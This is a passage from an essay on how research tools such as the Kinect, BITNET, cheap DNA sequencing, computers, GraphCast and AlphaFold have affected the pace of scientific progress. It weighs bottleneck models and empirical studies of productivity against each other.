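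The estimates by field are more systematic. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones fitted a formula of this type to hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found θ to be negative in every one. However, they compared the people who contributed to the work, not the machines. Jones thinks the same principles apply to both. They may, but a weak colleague can spoil a paper by leaving mistakes in it, which differs from what happens when one step of the work takes almost no time. Jones suggests that AI researchers could estimate θ directly by varying the inputs to each task in an experiment.

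Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which measures how easily one can replace the other, though the estimate comes from American factories. In Jones's formula, this corresponds to a θ of about −0.4. Machines that were infinitely good at their present tasks would then multiply progress by 3.9 instead of 2.25.

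The general pattern does not depend much on the exact value of θ. If the machines are a hundred times better and people keep all, half, a tenth or none of their tasks, the multiples are about 2.5, 12, 119 and 338 for θ = −1/2, and about 1.7, 4, 26 and 172 for θ = −3. The field gains little at first and a great deal as people give up their last tasks.

Epoch AI observes that software libraries have automated much of the programming in research, and laboratory equipment much of the manual work, without any explosion of progress. It admits that this evidence is of low quality. Strong bottlenecks could explain the pattern, but it is also possible that the automated tasks took up little of researchers' time.

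Fields surely differ in how much of their work machines can take over. Oettl (2026) points out in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that researchers in drug discovery and chip-making have to test designs physically, whereas an AI system developing software can go through almost every stage thousands of times without touching the physical world. Epoch AI judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do require abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those six was among the five most important. If machines took over exactly those six tasks and became a hundred times better at them, people would still do the other eight, and by the calculation in Jones's example the field would move about 5.4 times as fast. This treats all 14 tasks as equally important, which they are not, but a fivefold speedup would be a large change.

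### Are ideas getting harder to find?

A field may also need better tools just to maintain its pace. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity in various technologies as the technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 6.8 per cent a year.

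Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

These numbers depend on counting each doubling as the same amount of progress, whether it adds a few thousand transistors to a chip or a few billion. If Bloom and colleagues had instead counted the transistors added per researcher, productivity would have risen more than a hundred-thousandfold. They acknowledge this, and write that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

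In Benjamin Jones's model this corresponds to a φ below 1, so the growth rate falls as Z rises unless the field gets more people, money or better tools. The speedup from a single improvement in tools is then temporary. Suppose that each doubling of chip density is harder than the last by the amount Bloom and colleagues found, no matter how soon it comes, and that a new tool suddenly makes the field 2.25 times as fast. With a constant number of researchers, the field would make about twelve years' worth of ordinary progress in eight years and then be back at its old pace, though with permanently better chips.

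The findings are stronger evidence of rising difficulty than of bottlenecks. Chip designers got much better computers during those decades and still needed many more colleagues for each doubling, though nobody knows how many more they would have needed without better computers.

Recent work disputes even the claim that research is getting harder. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending had risen on average. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, the average firm's ratio rose by half from 1977, though it varies too much to be sure of the rise. Firms also produced three times as many "breakthrough" patents per dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones. But Fort and colleagues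 found that firms' growth, adjusted for their patents, had declined.

On this account, the bottleneck comes after the research. Asterisk gives the hypothetical example of plant breeders who keep producing better seeds that farmers are slow to buy. Average yields stagnate, even though the breeders are as inventive as ever. Slow adoption could explain the figures for crops and the whole economy. It is a less convincing explanation for chips, because the density of transistors on a new chip does not depend on how many people buy it. Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms can choose to patent more of their inventions.

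If Fort and colleagues are right, a better research tool may yield many more discoveries without making anyone much richer. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* expects the ideas of AI researchers to meet the same barriers. Benjamin Jones also thinks bottlenecks are nested. Curing one disease extends people's lives only so much if they then die of another, so a large gain would need progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions at once.

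### Changing the list of tasks

Amdahl's law and Jones's worked example both assume that researchers keep doing the same tasks after they get a new tool. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with faster computers run bigger calculations, rather than the same ones in less time. In the twelve-month study, a team whose computer became a hundred times faster could still spend four months on calculation and do a hundred times as much of it. By Gustafson's method, the team would do 34 times as much work in the same year, while Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5.

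The team won't necessarily learn 34 times as much from the larger calculation. It may learn even more than that if the calculation crosses a feasibility threshold. But if the calculation only adds decimal places, or hundreds more missile trajectories of the kind Hamming thought he could do without, the team might as well have finished in eight months.

Laboratories can also reorganise their work around a step that has become much faster. Blekhman describes a San Francisco company, Capable, that announced it could go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system is AI. To do this, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman attributes the speed to the reorganised laboratory, not the AI.

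A tool that changes little when it arrives can still make improvements to the other steps much more valuable. Suppose that design and testing each take sixty days. Cutting testing to one day makes the whole process about twice as fast. But if AI has already cut design to one day, the same improvement in testing takes the process from 61 days to two, which is about thirty times as fast. These gains may take a long time to appear. Economists noticed in the 1980s that computers had not raised measured productivity, and the gains came only in the late 1990s, after firms had reorganised their work.

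New tools can also give people new tasks. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* gives the example of automated DNA sequencing, which created demand for new skills and a new discipline, bioinformatics. Particle physicists, faced with a flood of data, developed new ways of checking observations, such as running several detectors based on different principles under separate international teams. In Jones's example, such new work matters most when automation is nearly complete. If machines that are a hundred times better take over everything people do now, but new duties leave people with a twentieth as many tasks as they started with, the multiple is about 103 instead of 225.

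Individual researchers have noticed something similar with AI. Fletcher writes in *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution (part 1 of n)* that AI "reallocates bottlenecks". A researcher can use it to move every project forward by one step, and then has a new bottleneck.

By the same arithmetic, most improvements change little, but improving a very poor tool can be very valuable. Suppose the two equally important tasks now have outputs of 1 and 0.01, because the tool for the second is so poor. Making the good tool infinitely better raises the harmonic mean by 1 per cent, while making the poor one ten times better raises it about ninefold.

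## Instruments: when scientists could measure more

Sometimes scientists can't begin to answer a whole class of questions because the instrument they need is too poor or doesn't exist. Before the telescope, no astronomer could have found the moons of Jupiter by reasoning alone. Some physicists and historians go further and argue that new tools have driven science more than new ideas have.

The physicist Freeman Dyson counted about twenty scientific revolutions driven by tools in the past 500 years, mostly in biology and astronomy, as Riazuddin (2004) reports in *Role of Mathematics in Physical Sciences*. Riazuddin lists only seven driven by concepts: quantum mechanics and the revolutions of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein. On this view, a new concept explains familiar facts in a new way, while a new tool turns up facts that need explaining. Galileo's telescope did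 this for astronomy. X-ray crystallography, which determines the arrangement of atoms in a crystal from how it scatters X-rays, did it for biology when it helped reveal the structure of DNA.

Dyson had predecessors. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Scientific tools and Innovation*, the historian Derek de Solla Price argued in 1963 that new laboratory techniques often come before theories. Peter Galison, a historian of physics, filled *Image and Logic* (1997) with circuit diagrams and drawings of instruments. Jogalekar (2010) notes in *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease* that Galison found a role for machinery even in Einstein's theory of relativity, the standard example of pure thought. Einstein worked in Bern, a centre of clock-making, and the theory grew out of thought experiments about clocks and moving rods.

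Thomas Kuhn made the best-known case that ideas drive scientific revolutions in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a revolution happens when scientists replace one framework of concepts with another that is incompatible with it. In his account, new instruments mostly make measurements more precise within the existing framework. By that standard, even a celebrated tool may not cause a revolution. Optogenetics lets neuroscientists switch chosen nerve cells on or off with light, which makes circuits of these cells easier to study. Many neuroscientists call it revolutionary, but Edward Boyden, who helped develop it, wrote in 2015 that it had not yet caused a major shift in the concepts of neuroscience.

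The score of twenty to seven is more an opinion than a measurement, because most episodes involve both tools and ideas. Watson and Crick needed X-ray images of DNA, but they found the double helix by building models. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz used new equipment to measure the speed of nerve signals. He thought the obstacle had been his colleagues' belief that the speed was infinite, not a lack of equipment. Kuhn's standard is also too strict for judging research capability. Neuroscientists can now test which cells make a mouse drink, so they can find out more than before, even if no textbook concept has changed.

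### Krauss's 761 discoveries

In *Redefining the scientific method* (2024), Alexander Krauss of the London School of Economics examined all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in science from 1901 to 2022, plus 228 others from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries. Krauss recorded which methods the main publication on each discovery used. Every Nobel-winning discovery relied on what Krauss calls a sophisticated method or instrument, such as a centrifuge, a laser or statistics.

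This result is weaker than it sounds, because Krauss counts mathematics as a method. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes involved no observation or experiment, and most people would call it an achievement of ideas. Krauss counts it as a use of tools, along with the other 6 per cent of discoveries that involved no observation. It is hard to imagine a modern discovery that wouldn't qualify under a definition this broad.

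Requiring the tool to be new is a more demanding test. *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) counts a discovery as relying on a new tool if someone had recently developed the tool and the discoverers were the first to apply it to their problem. It also treats borrowing a new technique from another field as one way of developing a new method, so a tool can be new to chemists some years after physicists built it.

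A companion study, *Predictable serendipity* (2026), uses the collection of discoveries to explain scientific luck. About one in six major discoveries involved a reported moment of serendipity. In typical cases, an improved microscope revealed cells, a discharge tube revealed X-rays, and a new spectrograph revealed a planet outside the solar system. The discoverers weren't looking for them, but they were using a powerful tool for the first time, and others with the same tool could have found the same thing. The study concludes that such breakthroughs come "shortly after" the new tool.

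The delay between a tool and a discovery looks shorter when measured from a later version of the tool. Physicists first detected gravitational waves in 2015, the same year they completed a much more sensitive version of the LIGO detectors. The earlier version had run on and off from 2002 to 2010 without detecting any. This is a clear case of a feasibility threshold, and the delay measured from the upgrade is less than a year. But the most famous result of X-ray diffraction, the structure of DNA, came 41 years after Max von Laue demonstrated the technique in 1912.

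The bigger problem is that Krauss sampled only successes. Suppose that new tools lay behind 90 of 100 great discoveries, and that each of the 90 used a different tool. If inventors had built 300 new tools in that time, 30 per cent of them led to a great discovery. If they had built 30,000, only 0.3 per cent did. The list of discoveries would look the same in both cases, because it leaves out the tools that didn't lead to one. It also leaves out ordinary research. If 95 per cent of forgotten papers used sophisticated methods too, those methods do little to explain why a few papers became famous.

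These gaps matter for Krauss's proposal to set up special laboratories for inventing methods. The ten tools behind the most Nobel-winning discoveries each cost less than $10,000 to develop in 2025 prices, and six of them cost less than $1,000. Ernest Lawrence built a working particle accelerator in 1929 for about $25 in that year's dollars. These low prices are only weak support for the proposal, because they mostly cover materials, not years of salary, and nobody has counted the cheap instruments that produced nothing useful. Krauss compares prize-winning tools with other prize-winning discoveries, so the comparison leaves those failures out.

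Zhang and colleagues compared 310,086 papers that used 88 large facilities, such as particle accelerators and neutron sources, with about three million papers by the same last authors, who usually lead the research team. Papers that used a facility cited more unusual combinations of journals and drew on more disciplines, especially outside physics. Comparing papers by the same scientist addresses the objection that large facilities attract better scientists, but scientists may still take their most unusual projects there, or the facilities may select such projects when they choose among applicants.

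### A camera for a video game

To find out how a tool affects research, economists look for one that suddenly became available for reasons unrelated to the research. One example is the Kinect, a $150 sensor that Microsoft launched on 4 November 2010 to let people play video games by moving their bodies. The sensor tracked movement in three dimensions. Researchers who wanted to do that had been paying $10,000 to $20,000 for a special camera and writing much of the software themselves.

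Microsoft intended the Kinect, a motion sensor, to work only with its games console. An electronics company offered $1,000 to anyone who could make it work with other machines, and doubled the prize after Microsoft threatened to involve the police. A week after the launch, a Spanish student who didn't own the console won the prize. Microsoft soon dropped its opposition, and laboratories could buy a motion sensor for about a hundredth of the old price.

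*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) followed computer scientists and electrical engineers for four years before and after the launch. It matched people who had already published on motion sensing with others who had similar publication records, numbers of co-authors and ranges of topics. The specialists went from 1.18 to 1.25 papers a year while the matched group fell from 1.21 to 1.15, a relative gain for the specialists of about 0.13 papers a year. The full estimate, which also accounts for career stage, is a 9 per cent increase. Specialists also covered about 8 per cent more topics each year.

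So a tool that was a hundred times cheaper, and that also did much of the programming, raised specialists' output by about a tenth, as the bottleneck model would predict. By Amdahl's law, if the Kinect had removed a task entirely and researchers had then produced 9 per cent more papers, the task would have taken up only about 8 per cent of their time. This estimate is crude, because many of these specialists also worked on other subjects and some may have used the time they saved for harder projects.

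Newcomers to motion sensing seem to have gained far more. Their output rose by 65 per cent compared with their matched group, or by 36 per cent excluding their papers on motion sensing. But Furman and Teodoridis defined newcomers as people who first published on motion sensing in 2011 or later, after the launch. People who write more papers are more likely to write one on motion sensing, so the newcomers would have tended to be people whose output was rising even if the Kinect had been useless. The 9 per cent figure for specialists doesn't have this problem, because they were chosen by what they had published before the launch.

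There is other evidence that outsiders entered the field. Before the Kinect, about 1 per cent of authors new to the database entered with a paper on motion sensing. That share rose by 31 per cent just after the launch and reached about two and a half times its old level by 2014, though publicity around the Kinect may explain part of the rise. In an earlier study of the Kinect launch, *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, Teodoridis found that the cheap sensor partly replaced motion-sensing specialists on research teams and made it easier for specialists from other areas to join, usually by working with a generalist.

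Other studies of tools that suddenly became accessible report larger effects, but they measure only how much more people used the tools. Furman and Teodoridis cite findings that putting biological materials in public collections increased the research that refers to them by 50 to 125 per cent, and that open access to certain laboratory mice increased the research citing them by 22 to 43 per cent. Such figures can rise without scientists learning any more than before, for example when a biologist switches from one kind of mouse to another.

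### A network for universities

BITNET, an early computer network, gave American universities e-mail and a way to exchange files. Three universities had connected by the end of 1981 and 225 by 1990. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, used this gradual spread to see how easier communication affected engineering research. They took the 270 American universities that published in seven leading electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. For each of the 36,315 possible pairs, they recorded whether researchers at the two universities had written a paper together in each year.

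After both universities in a pair had connected, they were about 40 per cent more likely to write a paper together in a given year than pairs in which at least one had not. When only one had connected, nothing changed, as one would expect if the network mattered. Collaboration didn't rise before the connection, but began to rise a year after it and rose more in the following two years. Agrawal and Goldfarb couldn't rule out every other explanation, since universities chose when to join, but the timing fits well with the network having caused the increase.

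The 40 per cent increase was small in absolute terms, about two more collaborating pairs of universities a year for every 3,000 connected pairs, because hardly any pairs wrote papers together to begin with. Pairs of a top-ranked and a middle-ranked university became 133 per cent more likely to collaborate, and the effect was greatest when the two were close together, like the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in Boston. E-mail apparently helped most where people could also meet. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the top universities ran the expensive experiments and sent data to their neighbours for analysis.

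None of this shows that engineers discovered more. The seven journals published roughly the same number of papers throughout, so a paper from a middle-ranked university displaced another paper. Agrawal and Goldfarb say they cannot tell whether overall productivity rose. Patents give a better indication. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger found in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (2022) that inventors with university connections patented more after their universities joined BITNET, mainly through new collaborations. The increase was limited to patents closely related to science, and company inventors without university ties showed no change.

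### The price of a genome

The Kinect and BITNET were modest tools. DNA sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical units in DNA, has improved about as much as any instrument ever has. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing one human genome at the centres it funds.

| Period | Cost at the start | Cost at the end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
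| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 35% |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 82% |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 | $525 | 22% |

The cost collapsed after 2007, when the centres replaced machines that read fairly long stretches of DNA, a few at a time, with machines that read millions of short fragments at once. By October 2011, the cost was about 12 years ahead of its earlier trend. If those four years count as a single event, this was a large level jump. But in the institute's quarterly figures, no single quarter added more than about two years to the lead. The faster rate of improvement did not last. After 2011 the cost fell more slowly than it had before 2007, so by 2022 the lead had shrunk to about eight years.

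Even so, the price fell far enough to make some old questions answerable. One was whether modern humans had children with Neanderthals. Researchers had compared a small part of Neanderthal DNA with ours and found no sign that they had, but could not yet read the rest of the genome. More than 95 per cent of the DNA in a typical Neanderthal bone comes from microbes, so a laboratory has to read at least twenty times as much DNA as it wants. Reading twenty times as much as in an ordinary genome project would have cost over $140 million at the price of October 2007, but about $1.4 million two years later. The new machines read DNA only in short fragments, but this was no handicap here because DNA that old has already broken into short pieces.

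In 2010, Svante Pääbo's group in Leipzig published a draft of the Neanderthal genome. It indicated that people outside Africa had inherited between 1 and 4 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals. The group spent much less than these sums because it read each part of the genome only about once on average and filtered out some of the microbial DNA. Even with these savings, the project would have cost about a hundred times more in 2007.

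Medical geneticists crossed a threshold at around the same time. To find the gene behind a rare inherited disease, they had usually needed large families with many affected members. Around 2010, a team in Seattle found the cause of Miller syndrome, which affects the face and limbs, by sequencing the protein-coding parts of the genomes of four patients from three families. This method made the search fairly routine for diseases with only a few known patients, where it might never have succeeded before.

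### New drugs per dollar

*Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (Jack Scannell and colleagues, 2012) found that the number of new drugs American regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling about 80-fold after inflation. This is the opposite of what one would expect if cheaper sequencing had sped up medical research as a whole. The paper calls the decline Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip).

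The tools of drug research had improved enormously over those decades. Scannell and colleagues noted that DNA sequencing had become over a billion times faster since the 1970s, and that a chemist could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year as before. They blamed the decline partly on things laboratory tools can't change. A new drug has to improve on all the old ones, which are now cheap, and regulators have become more cautious. They also suspected that companies relied too much on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single target in the body.

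A little arithmetic shows how such testing can disappoint. Suppose a company tests N molecules and picks the one with the highest score. If scores and real benefits to patients both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is r, then

expected benefit of the chosen molecule = r × expected highest score among N molecules

The score and the benefit are both measured in standard deviations above the average. The highest score averages about 3.85 among 10,000 molecules and about 4.86 among a million. Testing a hundred times as many molecules raises the expected benefit of the top-scoring one by 26 per cent. Increasing r from 0.4 to 0.5 raises it by 25 per cent. Scannell and Jim Bosley made this argument in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), and concluded that if laboratory tests became slightly worse at predicting results in people, this could cancel a tenfold or even hundredfold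 gain in speed.

Eroom's law no longer describes the industry well. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per research dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then rose somewhat. American regulators approved an average of 23 new drugs a year from 2001 to 2010 and about 46 a year from 2015 to 2024. But the big companies' research spending also roughly doubled, without adjusting for inflation, so each dollar bought only slightly more than before. A count of approvals also gives the same weight to a cure for hepatitis C and a minor variation on an existing drug, so it could miss an improvement in quality.

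Genetics does help companies choose which drugs to develop. In 2024, Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* that a drug programme was 2.6 times as likely to succeed if genetic evidence linked its target to the disease. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and trials are very expensive, so this could eventually matter a great deal. But so far, only a small minority of programmes have had such evidence. If a tenth had it, the overall success rate would be only 16 per cent higher than if none did.

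The best-known success of this kind did not depend on cheap genomes. In 2005, researchers in Dallas sequenced a single gene, PCSK9, in 128 people with low cholesterol and found that some had a broken copy. Drugs that block the gene's product reached patients in 2015. A new target commonly takes ten years or more to yield an approved drug, so the 2008 collapse in sequencing prices came too late to have ended Eroom's law around 2010. Cheap sequencing was a level jump in the tool, and within about three years it took questions about Neanderthals and rare diseases past a feasibility threshold. As of 2024, it had not produced a clear rate change in the number of new drugs per dollar companies spend.

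## Computers: when calculation became cheap

By the early twentieth century, physicists had the equations that govern how air moves, warms and cools, but nobody could solve them fast enough to forecast the weather. A forecaster divides the atmosphere into boxes and records the pressure, wind and temperature in each. The forecaster then uses the equations to calculate how each box will change over a short time, based on its own state and that of its neighbours. Repeating this step many times produces a forecast for the next day.

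Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist, tried forecasting the weather by hand while he was driving ambulances in France during the First World War. He calculated how the weather over a small area of central Europe would have changed over six hours on 20 May 1910. This took him about six weeks, some 170 times as long as the weather itself took to change. The result was also badly wrong, with pressure rising by 145 millibars when in fact it had hardly moved. In *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922), he guessed that 64,000 people working together could just keep pace with the weather of the whole world. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites a later estimate of 204,800.

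Richardson's forecast would have failed even with faster arithmetic. The meteorologist Peter Lynch later repeated the calculation by computer and traced the error to small inconsistencies between the measured winds and pressures, which the equations turned into enormous waves. When Lynch smoothed the measurements first, the same method gave a reasonable forecast. Forecasters therefore needed a way to handle imperfect data as well as faster calculation.

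In 1950, Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann computed 24-hour weather forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. They used a much simpler equation than Richardson's, which treated the atmosphere as a single layer and left out the waves that had ruined his result. Each forecast took about 24 hours to compute, including the time people spent handling punched cards. A forecast is useless if it arrives after the weather, so this was almost exactly the slowest speed that could be useful. In 2008, Peter and Owen Lynch ran the same forecasts on a mobile phone in less than a second.

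Weather services have used the extra speed for bigger calculations, as Gustafson would have expected, because nobody needs tomorrow's forecast within a second. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts narrowed its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Halving a box's length, width and height takes eight times as much computation, so shrinking the boxes this much in every direction would take about 13,000 times as much. Services also run each forecast many times from slightly different starting points to see how far the results diverge, which can multiply the work by another 50 to 100.

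Weather forecasting crossed a threshold around 1950 and then improved slowly and steadily for more than sixty years, without an obvious jump. American forecasts of the temperature three days ahead were wrong by an average of 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 and 3.0 degrees in 2017. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet, 2015) estimated that forecasts had gained about one day of useful range per decade.

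AI may since have produced a jump in weather forecasting. Google DeepMind trained a program called GraphCast on 39 years of past weather, without giving it the equations of motion. Remi Lam and colleagues reported in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023) that GraphCast beat the European Centre's main model on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine. The European Centre put its own AI model into daily use in February 2025, and reported that it was up to 20 per cent more accurate on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy.

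In June 2025, Google DeepMind said that a newer AI model predicted the paths of tropical cyclones five days ahead as well as the European Centre's physical model did three and a half days ahead. It estimated that a gain of this size would normally take more than a decade. If so, this was a level jump of about ten years in forecasting cyclone paths, though the result comes from DeepMind's own tests. The AI models still depend on physical models, which weather services use to turn scattered observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere. The AI models learn from those pictures and start their forecasts from them.

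### Ten times the computing for a third of a degree

Economists usually measure computing by what people spend on it. Thompson, Ge and Manso instead counted the calculations the machines could do, and compared this with results in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure and oil exploration. For chess they used the number of positions a program examined per second, and for weather the capacity of the American weather service's computers. For protein structure they multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the time they ran. The results in each field fitted a simple formula fairly well:

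performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Here a and b are constants for the field, and b is the gain from ten times as much computing.

| Field | Growth in computing power per year | Gain from ten times as much (b) | Share of variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 38% | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 95% | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 51% | about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% | 18–22 |
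| Protein structure | 145% | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 70% | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

In chess, a gain of 242 points takes a player from even games to scoring about 80 per cent. By the formula, a program gains as much by going from a thousand positions a second to ten thousand as by going from a million to ten million, although the second step takes a thousand times as many extra calculations. Steady progress therefore needs exponentially more computing. At the average growth rate in the table, the American weather service's computers became about a hundred million times as powerful between 1972 and 2017, which reduced its forecast error by less than three degrees.

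The reason is easiest to see in chess. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. Each further move multiplies the work by ten, so the depth of the search grows only with the logarithm of the computer's speed. Weather forecasting is similar because small errors in the starting data double every few days. A weather service must halve those errors to forecast a few days further ahead with the same accuracy.

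Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement. These percentages measure how closely the points lie to the fitted line, and almost any two quantities that rise steadily over the same decades will fit a line closely. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but answer that engineers test directly whether more computing helps, for example by letting a weather model run for two hours instead of one, and that the owners of these machines would not have kept paying so much for them if it didn't help.

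This is good evidence that computing power matters, but it doesn't show that software matters less. The paper cites an estimate that a modern chess program running on an ordinary personal computer from 1994 would have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second. Programmers were improving their methods while computers got faster, and much of the 88 per cent in chess presumably reflects both. Computing's contribution, as Thompson and colleagues count it, does include the software changes needed to use faster machines.

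The figures for oil are the least convincing. They come from one company, BP, because the data for three others were too sparse or too erratic. Thompson and colleagues also estimate that, with a fixed amount of computing, the success rate in finding oil fell by 14 percentage points a year as companies used up the easy sites. At BP's average rate of growth, new computers added only about 10 points a year. Together, these estimates imply that BP's success rate fell by about 80 points in twenty years, which is hard to believe.

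Oil exploration offers a clear example of a calculation that went from infeasible to feasible. Geologists map rock by sending sound waves into the ground and calculating what the echoes imply. In the late 1970s, they could do this only for flat slices, because the calculation for a solid block was too large. By 1982, they could map solid blocks. Companies that map in three dimensions strike oil or gas in about 70 per cent of wells, compared with 30 to 35 per cent for those that don't.

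Chess and Go programs also crossed a threshold when they beat the best human players, but the chess win was easier to foresee. IBM's engineers expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 rating points, and used this to plan the hardware they needed to beat Kasparov. For Go, the astrophysicist Piet Hut guessed in 1997 that a program might need a hundred years or more to beat the best humans. It took nineteen years, partly because programmers found a better way to search in 2006 and later added neural networks.

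### AlphaFold and the protein contest

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment may take years and cost $100,000 or more. Since 1994, research groups have entered a contest every two years to predict shapes from the sequence of amino acids alone. The judges compare the entries with unpublished experimental results. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a program puts close enough to the right place, and the judges have long treated a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result.

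Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, report that the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. Whether 2020 was a level jump depends on which years count as the earlier trend. If scores had been rising by a point a year before 2018, which is only a guess, AlphaFold was 18 years ahead of the trend in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 was a further 28 years ahead in 2020. If the trend is the 20 points gained between 2016 and 2018, AlphaFold 2 was only one year ahead. AI Impacts' rule of waiting for a third data point favours the larger numbers.

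The 2020 result surprised the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, a well-informed observer, but less than the first calculation suggests. After the 2018 contest, he wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that if the new trend continued, programs might more or less solve the problem in another four years, but they took only two. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he described the 2018 result as within the usual expectations of academic progress and the 2020 result as very different.

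More computing cannot easily explain the difference. Thompson and colleagues fitted a line to five data points, including both versions of AlphaFold. On that line, a 30-point gain would take about 30,000 times as much computing. DeepMind had also replaced the 2018 system with an entirely new design.

AlphaFold 2 crossed a feasibility threshold by giving biologists a usable model of almost any protein they were interested in. Experimenters had published about 130,000 distinct protein structures in fifty years. DeepMind released 365,000 predictions in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later, free of charge.

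Experimenters went on determining structures that a program could predict. They submitted them to the public archive at about the same rate as before, Hill and Stein found, and published as many papers about them in leading journals. One reason is that the predictions aren't perfect. In a comparison of about a hundred proteins, around 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were significantly out of place. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while biologists often want to know what shape the protein takes when a drug or another protein attaches to it. Hill and Stein add that experts may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for.

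Experimenters use the predictions in their own work. To turn X-ray measurements into a structure, they usually start from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, those who studied a protein with no known relative could use this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often than others. By early 2024 the gap was under ten points, and more than half of those who used the shortcut on such proteins started from an AlphaFold prediction.

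Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found a much larger effect among AlphaFold's users. Researchers who built on it submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures but published only 2.5 per cent more papers. The Innovation Growth Lab carried out the study with support from Google DeepMind. The study matched users with similar researchers, but early adopters may differ in ways their publication records don't show. The result could still fit with the flat total. If users were a tenth of the field, a 47 per cent increase in their output would raise the total by less than 5 per cent, which would be hard to notice.

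Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold has drawn experimenters towards unfamiliar proteins. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. They estimate that experimenters submitted 41 per cent more structures for a protein predicted with high confidence throughout than they otherwise would have. All of the increase came from further studies of proteins with known structures, and the new proteins that experimenters did solve were more often close relatives of those already solved. But Hill and Stein cite a study by Qian (2026) in which experimenters moved away from the proteins that AlphaFold predicts well.

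The evidence that AlphaFold widened research is better outside structural biology. Hill and Stein studied about 550,000 proteins, of which roughly 8 per cent already had an experimental structure. Biologists learned little from AlphaFold about those proteins but a great deal about the rest. The number of papers about the rest, excluding papers that report structures, rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the number about proteins with known structures. Because the increase is relative, some of these papers may have replaced papers about better-known proteins. In one case, the biochemist Andrea Pauli's group had been trying to find out how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. AlphaFold's predictions pointed to a group of three sperm proteins, one of which had no known role in reproduction, and experiments then supported the prediction.

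Drug research has changed less. In the three years after the first predictions appeared, Hill and Stein found no increase in published tests of drug-like molecules on proteins that had lacked a structure. The data are noisy and leave out companies' private tests. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold, but researchers who used it saw no overall increase in citations from clinical articles. It is too early to look for approved drugs.

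AlphaFold produced a level jump in prediction accuracy and took many proteins past a feasibility threshold, but researchers have found no rate change in experimental structures or early drug development. A program, rather than a person, now supplies the first model of most proteins, though people still run the experiments.

### Particle physics, where people kept the work

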